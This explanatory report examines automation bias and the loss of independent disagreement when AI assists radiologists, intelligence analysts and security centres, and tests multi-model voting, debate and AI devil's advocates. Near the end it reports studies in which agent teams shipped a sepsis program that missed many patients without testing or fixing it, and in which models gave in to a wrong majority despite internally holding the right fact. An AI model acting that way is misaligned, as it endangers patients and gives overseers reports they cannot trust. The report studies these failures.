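The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. Their experience protected them somewhat, but they still got more than half of these cases wrong.

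The experiment probably exaggerates how much harm the suggestions did. As Diagnostic Imaging reports, the radiologists never rated the mammograms without AI, so nobody knows how many of the 12 they would have got wrong anyway. They also had to choose an exact rating, and a slightly wrong rating doesn't necessarily change the decision to recall.

A newer experiment from the University of Nottingham did include unaided reading, and it used real errors made by a commercial AI product. The participants were ten British screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience, according to *Automation bias in action* by Taib, Partridge and colleagues. They read 60 test cases without AI and, six weeks later, with it. On the 14 cancers the AI had missed, the median reader's sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance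 on mammography* (July 2026).

By contrast, readers did better with the AI when it raised false alarms. They correctly cleared 39% of the healthy women it had wrongly flagged, up from 21% when they read alone. Readers can examine a mark and reject it, but nothing prompts them to look again when the AI misses a cancer. Eye-tracking showed that readers' gaze settled less often, and for slightly shorter periods, on scans where the AI had missed a cancer. These changes were small, so inattention may not explain the whole drop. The test set also contained far more cancers and AI errors than readers would see in an ordinary day's work.

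Explaining the AI's suggestions may reduce automation bias. In a Milan experiment, six radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI, then with AI and a heatmap showing which areas had influenced its suggestion. The researchers had altered 30% of the AI's recommendations. According to a summary of *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*, automation bias appeared in 36% of the cases where the researchers had made the recommendation wrong, and in about 17% once readers had heatmaps. But the heatmaps always came last, so practice with the same cases could account for part of the improvement.

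Readers can still do better overall with AI, even if they catch fewer of its mistakes. Another eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, used 150 mammograms and found that radiologists were more accurate on average with a real AI system than without it. If the software is usually right, readers gain more from following its correct suggestions than they lose from following its wrong ones.

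### Why it matters who judges first

When a radiologist judges a scan before seeing the AI's answer, agreement between the two is evidence that both are right, but a radiologist who sees the answer first may agree only because they copied it.

Suppose a group of women has 100 cancers, and the AI flags 80 of them. A radiologist finds 75% of those 80 when working alone and 90% with the AI's marks on the screen. Of the 20 that the AI misses, the radiologist finds 71% alone and 39% with AI, based on the Nottingham figures.

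| Arrangement | Of the 80 the AI flags | Of the 20 it misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 60 | 14 | 74 |
| Radiologist sees the AI's marks, then decides | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Both judge separately, and either can send a case to arbitration | 80 | 14 | 94 |

Showing the radiologist the AI's marks raises the total from 74 to 80, so the hospital would see an improvement, but it also makes the radiologist a poorer check on the AI. If the radiologist and the AI judge separately, 94 cancers reach arbitration, though arbitrators would dismiss some of them and have more false alarms to sort through.

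MASAI combined the two approaches. Radiologists first read each scan without the AI's marks and then switched them on, but they could see the overall risk score from the start. Lång and colleagues showed the score early because they expected a high score to make radiologists more alert and a low one to make them less likely to raise a false alarm.

However, a low score may make a real cancer easier to miss, just as rarity makes security threats easier to miss. The vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe raised this concern about AI triage in comments reported by Diagnostic Imaging (2025). A radiologist who knows that a scan belongs to a group with one cancer in 5,000 may not search it very hard. MASAI's interval cancer results suggest that this did no great harm overall, but Lång and colleagues warn that overreliance could grow once radiologists consider the AI safe.

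A person who reads after the AI doesn't always defer to it. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed annotations from either an AI system or another radiologist. Their odds of correcting a mistake were about twice as high when it came from the AI. They also corrected more mistakes when they knew the source of the annotations (19%) than when they didn't (14%).

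Most of this extra scrutiny went to false alarms. Across both human and AI first readers, the second readers dismissed 49% of false alarms but found only 38% of the cancers that the first reader missed. The final decisions were less accurate when AI read first (81% compared with 85%), because it raised more false alarms than the reviewers could remove.

### How intelligence work differs

Screening has a fixed question with two possible answers, so it is obvious when two readers disagree and what an arbitrator has to decide. Intelligence analysts often have to work out what the question is. Two analysts could agree that a troop movement is unusual and still disagree about whether it means an exercise, a bluff or a war.

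The two readers also look at much the same images. Double reading therefore tests whether separate judges make different errors, but it provides little evidence about how people pool facts that only one of them knows or come up with a new explanation. The closest it comes is in GEMINI, where reviewers dismissed more than half of the extra cases after looking at a woman's previous mammograms.

Cancer is rare among the women screened, but not nearly as rare as the ten threats in a million events in the earlier example. A screening programme can have a person look at every scan, unlike an agency with millions of records to check.

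Tumours also look much the same from one year to the next and don't adapt to evade the software, whereas Hamas learned where the cameras were and made its drills look routine. Even without an opponent, a software update can change how a detector performs. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian comparison, a newer version of the software used in MASAI gave its top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older version. For interval cancers, which people had missed, the figure stayed at about 45%.

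Feedback may be the most important difference. A biopsy usually shows within weeks whether a recall was justified, and cancer registries reveal many of the missed cases within two years. A programme that checks these records can find out if its AI system gets worse. Israeli officers also got feedback when quiet weeks followed Hamas's drills, but it was misleading.

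## AI in intelligence agencies and security operations centres

A breast-screening programme can check its AI against biopsies, but intelligence agencies seldom learn so clearly whether an assessment was right. They are still adopting AI quickly. American officials say it will help analysts, not replace them, and they plan to use it for particular steps in the analytic process. Disagreement among analysts is most at risk when software selects which reports they see, and when it drafts conclusions before they have formed their own.

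### What the agencies have announced

On 9 April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, described AI "coworkers" that the agency plans to build into its analysts' software. They would help draft key judgments (an assessment's main conclusions), compare drafts with the agencies' analytic standards, and do triage. They would also flag trends for analysts to examine. "It won't do the thinking for our analysts," Ellis said, according to GovExec's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). He expects that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision.

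Ellis also said that the CIA had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. News outlets differ on how much people were involved. GovExec reported only that AI had generated it. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described it as written "without human involvement", and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, citing Politico, called it "fully autonomous". Neither GovExec nor Semafor explains who chose the question, checked the sources or approved the text. People could have done all of this even if AI wrote the whole report, so even Semafor's version doesn't establish that nobody checked it.

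The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications, is reorganising partly around AI. It is creating five new organisations, including one for AI, according to a Washington Post report cited in *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’* (Otto, 2026). The change was due to begin in October 2026 and reach full capacity in January 2027 (Collins, 2026, *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*). The NSA's cybersecurity chief expects AI to do tasks that now take days or weeks "much faster" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). The agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the aim was to enhance analysts' abilities, because a model cannot replace their "creative thought process" (GovCIO Media, *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China*).

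In a June 2026 memorandum, the president also ordered the agencies to buy AI faster, according to Collins. At the end of that month, the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, promised to take "smart risks" and "course correct as we go" (CIA, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, 2026). To correct course, an agency has to notice its mistakes, and disagreement among analysts helps it do so.

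### Five steps where colleagues disagree

These officials describe software that filters what analysts read and drafts what they write. None of them proposes to send a detector's output straight to the president. The table shows how such software could affect the checks at each step.

| Step | How colleagues check each other | What AI may do | Effect on the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting reports | Different people notice different things in the same material | Rank reports and flag trends | Removes it for anything the software leaves out |
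| Framing the question | Someone asks a question that nobody assigned | Answer the question it receives | Moves it to whoever writes the instructions |
| Drafting | Analysts compare conclusions they reached separately | Write a first version of the key judgments | Removes it if analysts read the draft first, keeps it if they judge first |
| Coordinating between agencies | Each agency defends its view or records a dissent | Pass results from one program to another | Keeps it only if people still see and argue over the differences |
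| Review | A senior colleague questions the author | Compare the draft with written standards | Keeps the check on form but may weaken the questioning |

AI can also add a check at the selection step by searching the material that people never read, which is most of what agencies collect. William Adkins, a senior official at the agency that runs American spy satellites, told the conference where Kosiba spoke that his agency didn't have enough people to go through all its data. Agencies lose a check when several people who used to read the same reports now read only what the software picks out.

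The way a task is framed is easier to overlook. The Unit 8200 sergeant compared Hamas's drills with its captured invasion plan without being asked. The army was concentrating on rockets, and software instructed to track rockets could have done that perfectly and still missed the connection. A general-purpose model might have found it if someone had given it both sets of documents and an open question. The choice of documents and question would then matter as much as the model's ability, but few colleagues might see that choice.

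Ellis's distinction between thinking and drafting is hard to maintain for key judgments, because whoever writes the first version decides which view comes first and how much doubt to express. In the key judgments of the 2002 Iraq estimate, the Energy Department's objection took up one sentence in parentheses. A shared draft may also give every analyst the same starting opinion. In the pilot-selection experiment, groups whose members all initially favoured the same wrong candidate did worse than groups whose members favoured different wrong candidates. An analyst who writes down her own conclusion before opening the AI's draft avoids starting from the draft's opinion.

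Coordination may change most. Major General Robert Kinney, the DIA's chief AI officer, imagines an agent that manages intelligence collection talking to agents for operations, logistics and planning within a military command. DefenseScoop's *DIA’s artificial intelligence chief envisions ‘agent-to-agents’ interactions that support military operations* (2026) reports that he wants people involved in every irreversible decision, such as firing weapons, and that officials are considering how to avoid over-reliance. But mistakes can also build up in routine exchanges between agents. If one agent estimates that a convoy is 60% likely to carry missiles and the next treats their presence as a fact, nobody will object, because nobody will know the claim was uncertain. Analysts made this mistake with the Iraqi tanker trucks. Well-designed agents could do better by always passing on the probability.

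In AFCEA's *AI, Data-Sharing and Avoiding the Next ‘Failure of Imagination’*, David Cattler, formerly NATO's intelligence chief, asks what will happen if allies use different models that reach different conclusions from partly the same data. He points out that NATO has 32 members with 85 intelligence and security services, and that it acts by consensus. Different models would at least make disagreement visible. If all 32 countries used the same model, they would agree more easily, but their agreement would be weaker evidence that they were right.

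During review, software can compare every draft with written standards, which a busy editor may not have time to do. A good reviewer also asks the author why she rejected another explanation. Kosiba has promised that a human will always "double-, triple-check" what models produce, but according to ExecutiveGov, he was talking about compliance with the law. Checking for legal compliance can miss a wrong judgment about whether an enemy will attack.

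Some proposals would also shorten the time between steps. *Spycraft and Intelligence in the AI Era* (2025), published in the CIA's journal, describes collection, analysis and dissemination happening at the same time. Handovers are slow, but they give someone who did not write the assessment a chance to object. Policymakers may also bypass the pipeline. Rebecca Hersman, a researcher on AI governance, warned that leaders frustrated by opaque intelligence may turn to their own language models, according to *Expert Panel Scrutinizes the Tradecraft Implications of AI* (2026), a conference account by NSDPI, a University of Virginia institute. A leader who did this would lose all five checks, even if the agencies had kept them.

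### Mainstream readings and missing mentors

In June 2026, a researcher at the National Intelligence University, which educates American intelligence staff, argued that generative AI takes part in analysts' reasoning, whereas earlier technology mostly gave them more data. By the time an analyst weighs the evidence, a model may already have framed the problem and set out the options. She expects this to steer analysts towards the most common interpretations and to reduce the exchanges with mentors through which junior analysts learn judgment. Analysts under time pressure may also accept a confident draft without enough thought.

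She also wrote that AI cannot think, and that language models can generate patterns but not new knowledge. The claim about new knowledge became outdated in 2026, when AI proofs settled open problems in mathematics.

Her warning about mainstream readings applies even if a model is capable of original work. Such a model may still give a conventional answer to a routine request, and twenty analysts who send it the same request may get twenty similar drafts. If an Aman analyst in September 1973 had given it the directorate's files and asked why Egyptian troops were massing, it might well have repeated the concept, because the files would have been full of assessments that supported it. A more capable model could make the problem worse by giving analysts better reasons to defer to it. Analysts also have no equivalent of a mathematical proof checker that could confirm an unpopular reading of an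 enemy's intentions before the enemy acts.

She reasons from theories of how people think together, and presents no data showing that analysts' conclusions have become more alike or that mentoring has declined. She also warns that models generate many convincing but wrong hypotheses, which would tend to make conclusions less alike by giving analysts more explanations to consider. The effect probably depends on whether analysts ask a model for one answer or several, and whether they have already formed a view.

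AI could also either improve or weaken mentoring. An AI coworker that checks drafts against analytic standards might give junior analysts more feedback than an overworked manager does, but that feedback would mostly be limited to what the standards cover. A mentor may also know that a particular source exaggerates, or remember how the agency misread a similar crisis. Junior analysts may not learn these things if they stop asking their mentors.

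### Time for challenge, and a record of it

Supporters of AI reply that analysts have too little time to challenge one another. Susan Kalweit, then director of analysis at the agency that studies satellite imagery, said its analysts spent 47% of their time monitoring known activity at known places. She wanted AI to cut this to less than 15% and present anomalies for them to investigate, according to MeriTalk. The cut would free almost 13 hours of a 40-hour week.

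Whether error correction improved would depend on how the agency used those hours. Kalweit wanted analysts to study unfamiliar places and behaviour, which could expose mistaken assumptions. Managers could also use the time to produce more reports or to cover another country, just as Unit 8200 gave Iran priority over Gaza. Monitoring also teaches people what normal looks like. The observers on the Gaza border watched the fence every day, so they noticed that visits to it were becoming more frequent. Someone who sees only alerts knows less about what is normal, so she is less able to question the software's baseline.

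*After the Intelligence Cycle*, a Cipher Brief essay by people building an AI-based intelligence team, argues that finished reports seldom include the alternatives analysts considered or their doubts about sources. It proposes that software record each judgment and its sources when the analyst makes it, and keep that record unchanged. The team could then use Brier scores to see who had been right, and trace an error to the assumption that caused it.

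Such a record might have helped with Curveball by linking the doubts about him to the judgments that depended on him. Scoring would also be an improvement, since RAND researchers found that American agencies did not check whether their judgments were accurate. But a record can only contain doubts that someone has already had, and in 2002 the majority kept its conclusion even though the dissenters had put their doubts in writing.

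The essay was written by people with a stake in this approach, but it acknowledges that the approach has no long track record. It claims that the approach makes accuracy measurable, not that it makes analysts more accurate. It also leaves judgment to people, because a model's account of its reasoning may not be the real reason for its conclusion. The essay therefore supports giving analysts better tools, but offers no support for removing them.

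### Could an AI draft meet Directive 203?

ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* refers questions of analytic bias to Directive 203, the post-Iraq rules on sources, uncertainty, assumptions and alternatives. This leaves a gap because Directive 203 does not explicitly address the role of technology, as McMahon (2024) pointed out in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*. According to MeriTalk, a separate standard covers how analysts should cite AI-generated material.

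McMahon, a government intelligence analyst, worked out what AI would have to do to meet two of the directive's nine analytic tradecraft standards. One is to distinguish clearly between evidence, assumptions and judgments. Suppose a surveillance team sees a suspected spy drive through red lights and go the wrong way down a one-way street. An AI tool should report these facts and cite the original record. If it reports only that the suspect drove "evasively", it has replaced the evidence with a conclusion. It should also state and support the assumption that such driving is a way to escape surveillance. If a later report shows that someone else was driving, the tool should change its conclusion.

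The standard on alternatives would require it to offer a plausible rival explanation and show why that explanation was less convincing.

Current models can write text in this form, but the text may not reflect how the model reached its conclusion. Amy McAuliffe, a former CIA executive, told the Virginia conference in April 2026 that AI could not yet explain its decisions and reasoning. Hersman added that models tend not to indicate when they lack an answer, which makes it harder to meet the directive's standard on uncertainty.

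People have a similar weakness. Some of the British analysts who used ACH reached conclusions that didn't match their own matrices. But colleagues can question a human author about her experience and what she left out. For a model, McMahon's example of the mistaken driver suggests that changing one fact and checking whether the conclusion changes as it should is a better test than asking for an explanation.

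A model that met the standards might still not produce useful disagreement. It could describe the rocket explanation for Iraq's aluminium tubes fairly, rate it less likely, and pursue it no further, much as the agencies did.

### Will analysts overrule the software?

All these plans rely on people to reject bad output. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public on a task closer to security work than reading mammograms is. In the 2026 experiment, participants classify ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After answering, they receive a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, which may be right or wrong. The researchers compare the participants' decisions before and after the advice.

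This design can isolate automation bias better than the first mammography experiment, in which radiologists never rated the scans without AI. If a participant switches from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the advice, the advice probably caused the error. Because the design includes human advisers, it also separates trust in machines from a general willingness to take advice. However, an analyst who starts from an AI draft has no earlier answer of her own to defend, so she may be easier to sway than the participants in this experiment.

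The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they viewed AI more favourably. An analyst can accept an AI draft in seconds, but to reject it she may have to search the files and write another.

Some research is more reassuring. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used online workers, who have a reason to hurry, on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks that matched their real work, the bias was much weaker or absent.

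Intelligence analysts should therefore resist bad suggestions better than online workers do, but expertise is not enough on its own. When experienced screening readers in the Nottingham experiment used the AI, they found far fewer of the cancers it had missed than they did when reading alone.

### Alert triage in security operations centres

A security operations centre watches an organisation's networks for intruders. Traditionally, junior analysts read the alerts, close those that look harmless and escalate the rest to senior colleagues. The senior analysts may disagree about an escalated alert, but usually nobody rechecks a closed one. When AI takes over this first reading, it therefore often replaces one person's judgment rather than a disagreement between analysts.

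AI anomaly detection may not even replace a careful reading. Each staff member at the American supercomputing centre faced more than 2,600 network alerts a day. It would be fair to compare the AI with the rules and shortcuts that analysts already use to get through such a queue.

Speed is the main argument for automation. Paul Nakasone, who led the NSA until 2024 and now sits on OpenAI's board, said intruders took hours to spread through a network in 2018 but an average of 29 minutes in 2025. The figures, which Otto reports, come from CrowdStrike, which sells security software, and don't show whether AI triage catches more attackers. But because attackers move so quickly, a centre might let software isolate a computer before people argue about the alert.

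Tests suggest that language models are better at sorting than at analysis. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) tested them on three stages of threat researchers' work: judging the relevance of 488 articles, searching 55 web pages for further information and drafting a report. According to *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey, the models sorted the articles adequately but did worse at the later stages. None produced a draft that analysts would accept when it had to settle a complex question of who was behind an attack. An earlier evaluation, *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025), used 350 threat reports and found that models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral gave inconsistent answers and poorly calibrated confidence.

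Current models are far more capable than those tested, so the failures may no longer occur. If the pattern has persisted, AI is safer to use for triage than for drafting key judgments, which is the use the CIA has in mind.

A centre can easily measure the time it saves, but missed attacks are much harder to count. Suppose it receives 50,000 alerts a day, of which five come from successful attacks. The AI closes 47,500 of them, including one of the five. If an analyst rereads 500 closed alerts a day, chosen at random, she will find a missed attack about once every 95 days. The centre could go months without learning that its software misses a fifth of the alerts from successful attacks.

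Replacing many analysts with one system can also make errors more alike. An intruder might set off one similar alert on each of five shifts. If a different analyst reads each alert, each has a 30% chance of recognising it, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them does is 83%. An AI system might recognise 60% of such intruders, but if it treats all five alerts alike, the repeats don't help and it still misses 40%. The human advantage disappears if all five analysts have learned to ignore that type of alert, because their errors then overlap too. Software that links the five alerts could also catch more intruders than either arrangement.

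Junior analysts may also lose training, because closing thousands of harmless alerts is one way to learn what a network normally does. Nakasone said that only 10% of the government's national security workforce is under 30, while 13.5% could retire immediately. If agencies also automate entry-level work, they may later have too few people with the experience to overrule the software. However, the earlier experiment on training with false alarms suggests that analysts learn poorly from a queue of mostly false alarms. AI could improve training if senior analysts used it to select instructive cases and discussed them with junior colleagues.

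No known study has directly measured how much disagreement an intelligence agency or security centre lost when AI took over part of its analysts' work. A security centre could start by counting in its own records how often one analyst overturned another's decision before and after the change, and how often the reversal was right. An intelligence agency would find this harder, because analysts make many of their objections in conversation or in drafts that nobody keeps.

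## Can AI models supply the disagreement?

An agency that cuts its analyst teams could try to get disagreement from AI instead. It could put the same question to several models, have them debate one another, or have a model argue against the people who remain.

So far, using several models, having them debate, and using AI as a devil's advocate don't look like good replacements for people who think differently. The best models often make the same mistakes, debate between models seldom does much better than a vote that uses the same amount of compute, and AI devil's advocates have had small or uncertain effects on what groups decide. A model that judges each case independently of people is more promising, because its mistakes can differ from theirs.

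### Different models, the same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied the answers that hundreds of models gave to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. It measured how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong. It looked only at mistakes because two accurate models agree on most questions by being right.

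| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Stanford's HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The chance figures assume that a model picks at random among the wrong answers. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and people choose them too, so part of the overlap probably comes from the questions.

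Models from the same company, or built on the same architecture, shared more mistakes. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies. On HELM, having the same developer raised the agreement by about 2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy raised it by about 5. Buying models from several companies is therefore a weak safeguard. An agency that upgrades all its models may make fewer mistakes, but its models may share more of those that remain.

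Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each picked a model at random to rank job applicants and then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if every employer had ranked them at random. Some of these applicants were probably unsuitable, so good independent judges would have rejected many of them too. But anomaly detection models could likewise all miss the same spy if they tend to misjudge the same records as harmless.

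Newer measurements support the same conclusion. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges that choose the better of two answers. On one benchmark, the errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Google's Gemini. By the formula for correlated errors, five judges with a correlation of 0.42 are equivalent to about 1.9 independent judges, and adding more cannot raise that number above 2.4.

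Pairing a leading model with an open-weight one, whose parameters anyone can download, lowered the correlation to 0.07. Such a mixture provides more independent evidence, but it didn't always produce the most accurate majority vote, presumably because the weaker judges made more mistakes of their own.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a similar figure using nine models from seven families, which judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. The panel was worth between 2.0 and 2.5 independent votes and did not meaningfully outperform its best member. Reweighting the votes didn't help, because the votes lacked the information needed to improve the result.

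Human analysts also share training, sources and assumptions, so the fair comparison is between AI models and a real team of analysts. Kim and colleagues cite research on creative tasks in which different models' responses were much more alike than different people's. But analysts from one office may vary less than those people did.

### One model in several roles

A cheaper option is to run several copies of one model and tell each to play a different part, such as a military analyst, an economist or a sceptic. The instructions change how each copy approaches the question, but all the copies learned from the same data. If the model wrongly associates a certain aluminium alloy with centrifuges, a copy told to play a rocket engineer has that association too.

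Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) tested personas on 23 small open-weight models in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*. They drew the personas for each team from a list of 50 unusual characters, including a Zen master who speaks in koans. Teams of three with nearly identical personas scored 7.3 points lower on common-sense questions than teams with no personas. More varied personas lowered scores slightly less, but the added variety did not affect how often the copies of a model disagreed in their first answers.

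Larger models may do better with varied personas. Llama 4 Scout, the largest model in the experiment, did better on two kinds of question with varied personas than with a simple vote, but this is only one model.

Roles might be more useful if they divide the work of checking. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, built a "tribunal" for judging factual claims. Two roles quote evidence about the claim, and one of them looks for counter-evidence and missing qualifications. Ordinary code checks that the quotations are real. An auditor then judges what each quotation establishes, without knowing which role offered it or what that role said it proved, and the code determines a verdict from the quotations that remain.

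Every method had the same evidence on 300 claims. A single small model judged 186 correctly. Asking it five times, with the evidence in a different order each time, and taking a majority vote raised this to 196. Using the tribunal's verdicts to correct the single model gave 195, at a similar cost. The tribunal on its own got at most 164 right, because it gave no verdict on almost half the claims.

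The choice of auditor affected the outcome much more than the choice of models that gathered the quotations. But using an auditor from a different model family did not make the tribunal's verdicts more accurate or more independent of the original judge. Unlike a vote, the tribunal produces a list of quotations that a person can check.

### How a debate between models works

In a typical debate, each model first answers the question alone. It then reads the other models' answers and reasoning, and keeps or changes its own answer. After a few rounds, a majority vote on the latest answers decides the result.

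Since the debate ends in a vote, comparing it with one model working alone exaggerates what the discussion adds. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared it with a vote on the answers given before any discussion, using five copies of a small model and averaging the results over seven benchmarks. With a Qwen model, the vote got 76.9% right, while debate got 73.8% after two rounds and 70.5% after five. With a Llama model, the figures were 72.4%, 69.3% and 67.6%. Almost all of the vote's lead with Qwen came from arithmetic. The vote also needed fewer calls to the model.

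Choi and colleagues explain the result with a mathematical model of how confidence changes. Suppose an AI model's confidence is a bag of six tokens for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so it gives the right answer 60% of the time. It reads five answers and adds a token for each. If the other copies are also right 60% of the time, it adds three tokens for the right answer and two for the wrong one, on average. The bag then holds nine tokens for the right answer and six for the wrong one, which is still 60% right.

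In a single debate, five right answers would raise the model's confidence to 73%, and five wrong ones would lower it to 40%. But the model's expected confidence stays the same from round to round, a property mathematicians call a martingale.

This result depends on the assumption that models count answers without weighing the reasons for them. If a model recognised a good argument, it would give the right answer extra weight, and debate would help. Choi and colleagues did improve debate by giving correct answers more influence than wrong ones, but in practice it is hard to know which answers are correct.

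Ferreira and colleagues compared debate with voting, using nine answers from each method. In the debate, three copies of a model each answered once per round for three rounds, while the vote used nine separate answers. The table gives average accuracy across the 23 models.

| Questions | One answer | Debate | Vote on nine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic subjects | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
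| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

The models also processed 3.4 times as much text in the debate as in the vote, because they had to reread one another's answers. Using three different models instead of three copies of one model didn't change the conclusion. Across 80 such mixed teams, debate scored about one point lower than a vote among the same models.

Other studies found small differences between debate and voting. In *MADIAVE* (2025), models inferred product features that listings did not state outright. Debate got 87.9% right and voting 86.7%, with ten model calls each. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate only slightly beat voting on average, because its wins and losses largely cancelled out.

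Some of the gain from debate may come from giving each model a second try. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), copies of a model did at least as well on a set of hard academic questions when they revised their answers independently as when they debated.

Most of these tests gave every model the same question and the same facts, so the models had no separate information to share. Discussion is more useful in a hidden profile, where each member holds different evidence. Ferreira and colleagues note that earlier research found the clearest benefits from debate when participants had different information. An agency might therefore gain more by giving each model different files than by having several models argue over the same ones.

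### When a correct minority gives way

Debate can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that models starting in a correct majority ended up right more than 97% of the time, but that pressure from a majority made models less likely to correct errors on their own.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) measured the effect of dissent on how often a model goes along with a group's wrong answer. Each model saw the answers of seven others, some of which rejected the wrong answer. The table shows the results.

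| Allies among the seven | Small models | Medium models | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| 1 | 29.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 25.2% | 11.5% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 15.2% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 3.5% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

A single ally greatly reduces conformity in people but did not reduce it in the small and medium models. Those models mostly stopped conforming only as the wrong answer lost its majority. Large models conformed much less even without an ally, and each ally reduced their conformity further, so the leading models may have less of this problem.

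A model that switches to the majority's answer may still hold the information behind its first answer. *Silent Dissent* (2026) tested models on questions that require an intermediate fact. For example, naming the capital of a composer's home country requires knowing the country. Scripted peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, and the study examined the models' internal activity as they replied. Models that switched often still represented the intermediate fact behind their own answer. Models can therefore agree at the end of a debate while some still hold information that supports a different answer.

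One small model, Qwen3.5-4B, gave in on 8% of questions when its own earlier answer was visible and on 89% when that answer was hidden.

The debates that Ferreira and colleagues ran corrected more answers than they spoiled, with models making a helpful change in 7.6% of cases and a harmful one in 4.0%. Mixed teams also overturned 64% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 43% for teams of identical copies. But an operator who sees a model change its answer can't easily tell whether it corrected a mistake or just gave in to the other models. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) names this as a gap in existing debate methods.

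### Teams of agents in which nobody checks the whole

The experiments so far had models answer questions, but AI agents increasingly divide up large tasks. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of a manager and eight programmers that all ran on the same Claude model from Anthropic.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. The data made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to favour. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team built the program than when the model built it alone. The gap was about 35 points for two other models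 and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

More capable models didn't always have larger gaps. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 for the others.

Srinivasan and colleagues then added the kinds of checking that human teams use. A group chat helped two of the models somewhat on the sepsis task but was unreliable overall. Having programmers review each other's work didn't reliably close the gap. Neither did review by dedicated reviewers or the manager, even when they were told to focus on safety.

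The agents' records suggest why. Agents in a team were less likely to test the finished program on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover the fault, they were less likely to fix it, because it was often outside their assigned part. On the sepsis task, these three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The evidence for this explanation was weaker on the news task.

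Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, worked well with three of the five models on the sepsis task. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. An independent ethics lead also helped in consulting tasks, where the team's proposals had been less ethical than a single agent's.

The safety score measures which goal the agents favoured, not their accuracy. A program that catches more sepsis also costs more, and Srinivasan and colleagues treated the single agent's choice as correct. They also tested only Claude models. Still, a similar failure occurred before the 2023 attack on Israel, when Shin Bet managers held back a credible tip because they assumed other intelligence would confirm an attack. More reviewers would not have helped if they had all made the same assumption.

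### An AI devil's advocate in a human group

A model could instead challenge people. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test in which 350 people in 120 small online groups predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years. Each person made a prediction alone and then saw the recommendation of a separate AI system, which was right about two-thirds of the time. The group then discussed the case, its members made their final predictions, and the majority prediction became the group's decision.

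Some groups had no devil's advocate. In the others, a language model objected either to the AI's recommendation or to the group's majority view. It either posted three short criticisms at the start or took part in the whole discussion.

Only the version that challenged the AI throughout the discussion made groups significantly more accurate, by 0.135 standard deviations, or roughly six percentage points. The evidence is thin (p = 0.047). With four versions compared against the control groups, there was nearly a one-in-five chance that at least one would reach that level by luck. The improvement also came mainly from defendants similar to those in the AI's training data. Groups did not reliably improve on the kind of defendant the researchers had left out of that data, where the AI was wrong most often and people most needed to challenge it.

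Having the model challenge the majority had no significant effect. Chiang and colleagues suggest that its arguments weren't persuasive enough. The model was GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, so a newer one might do better.

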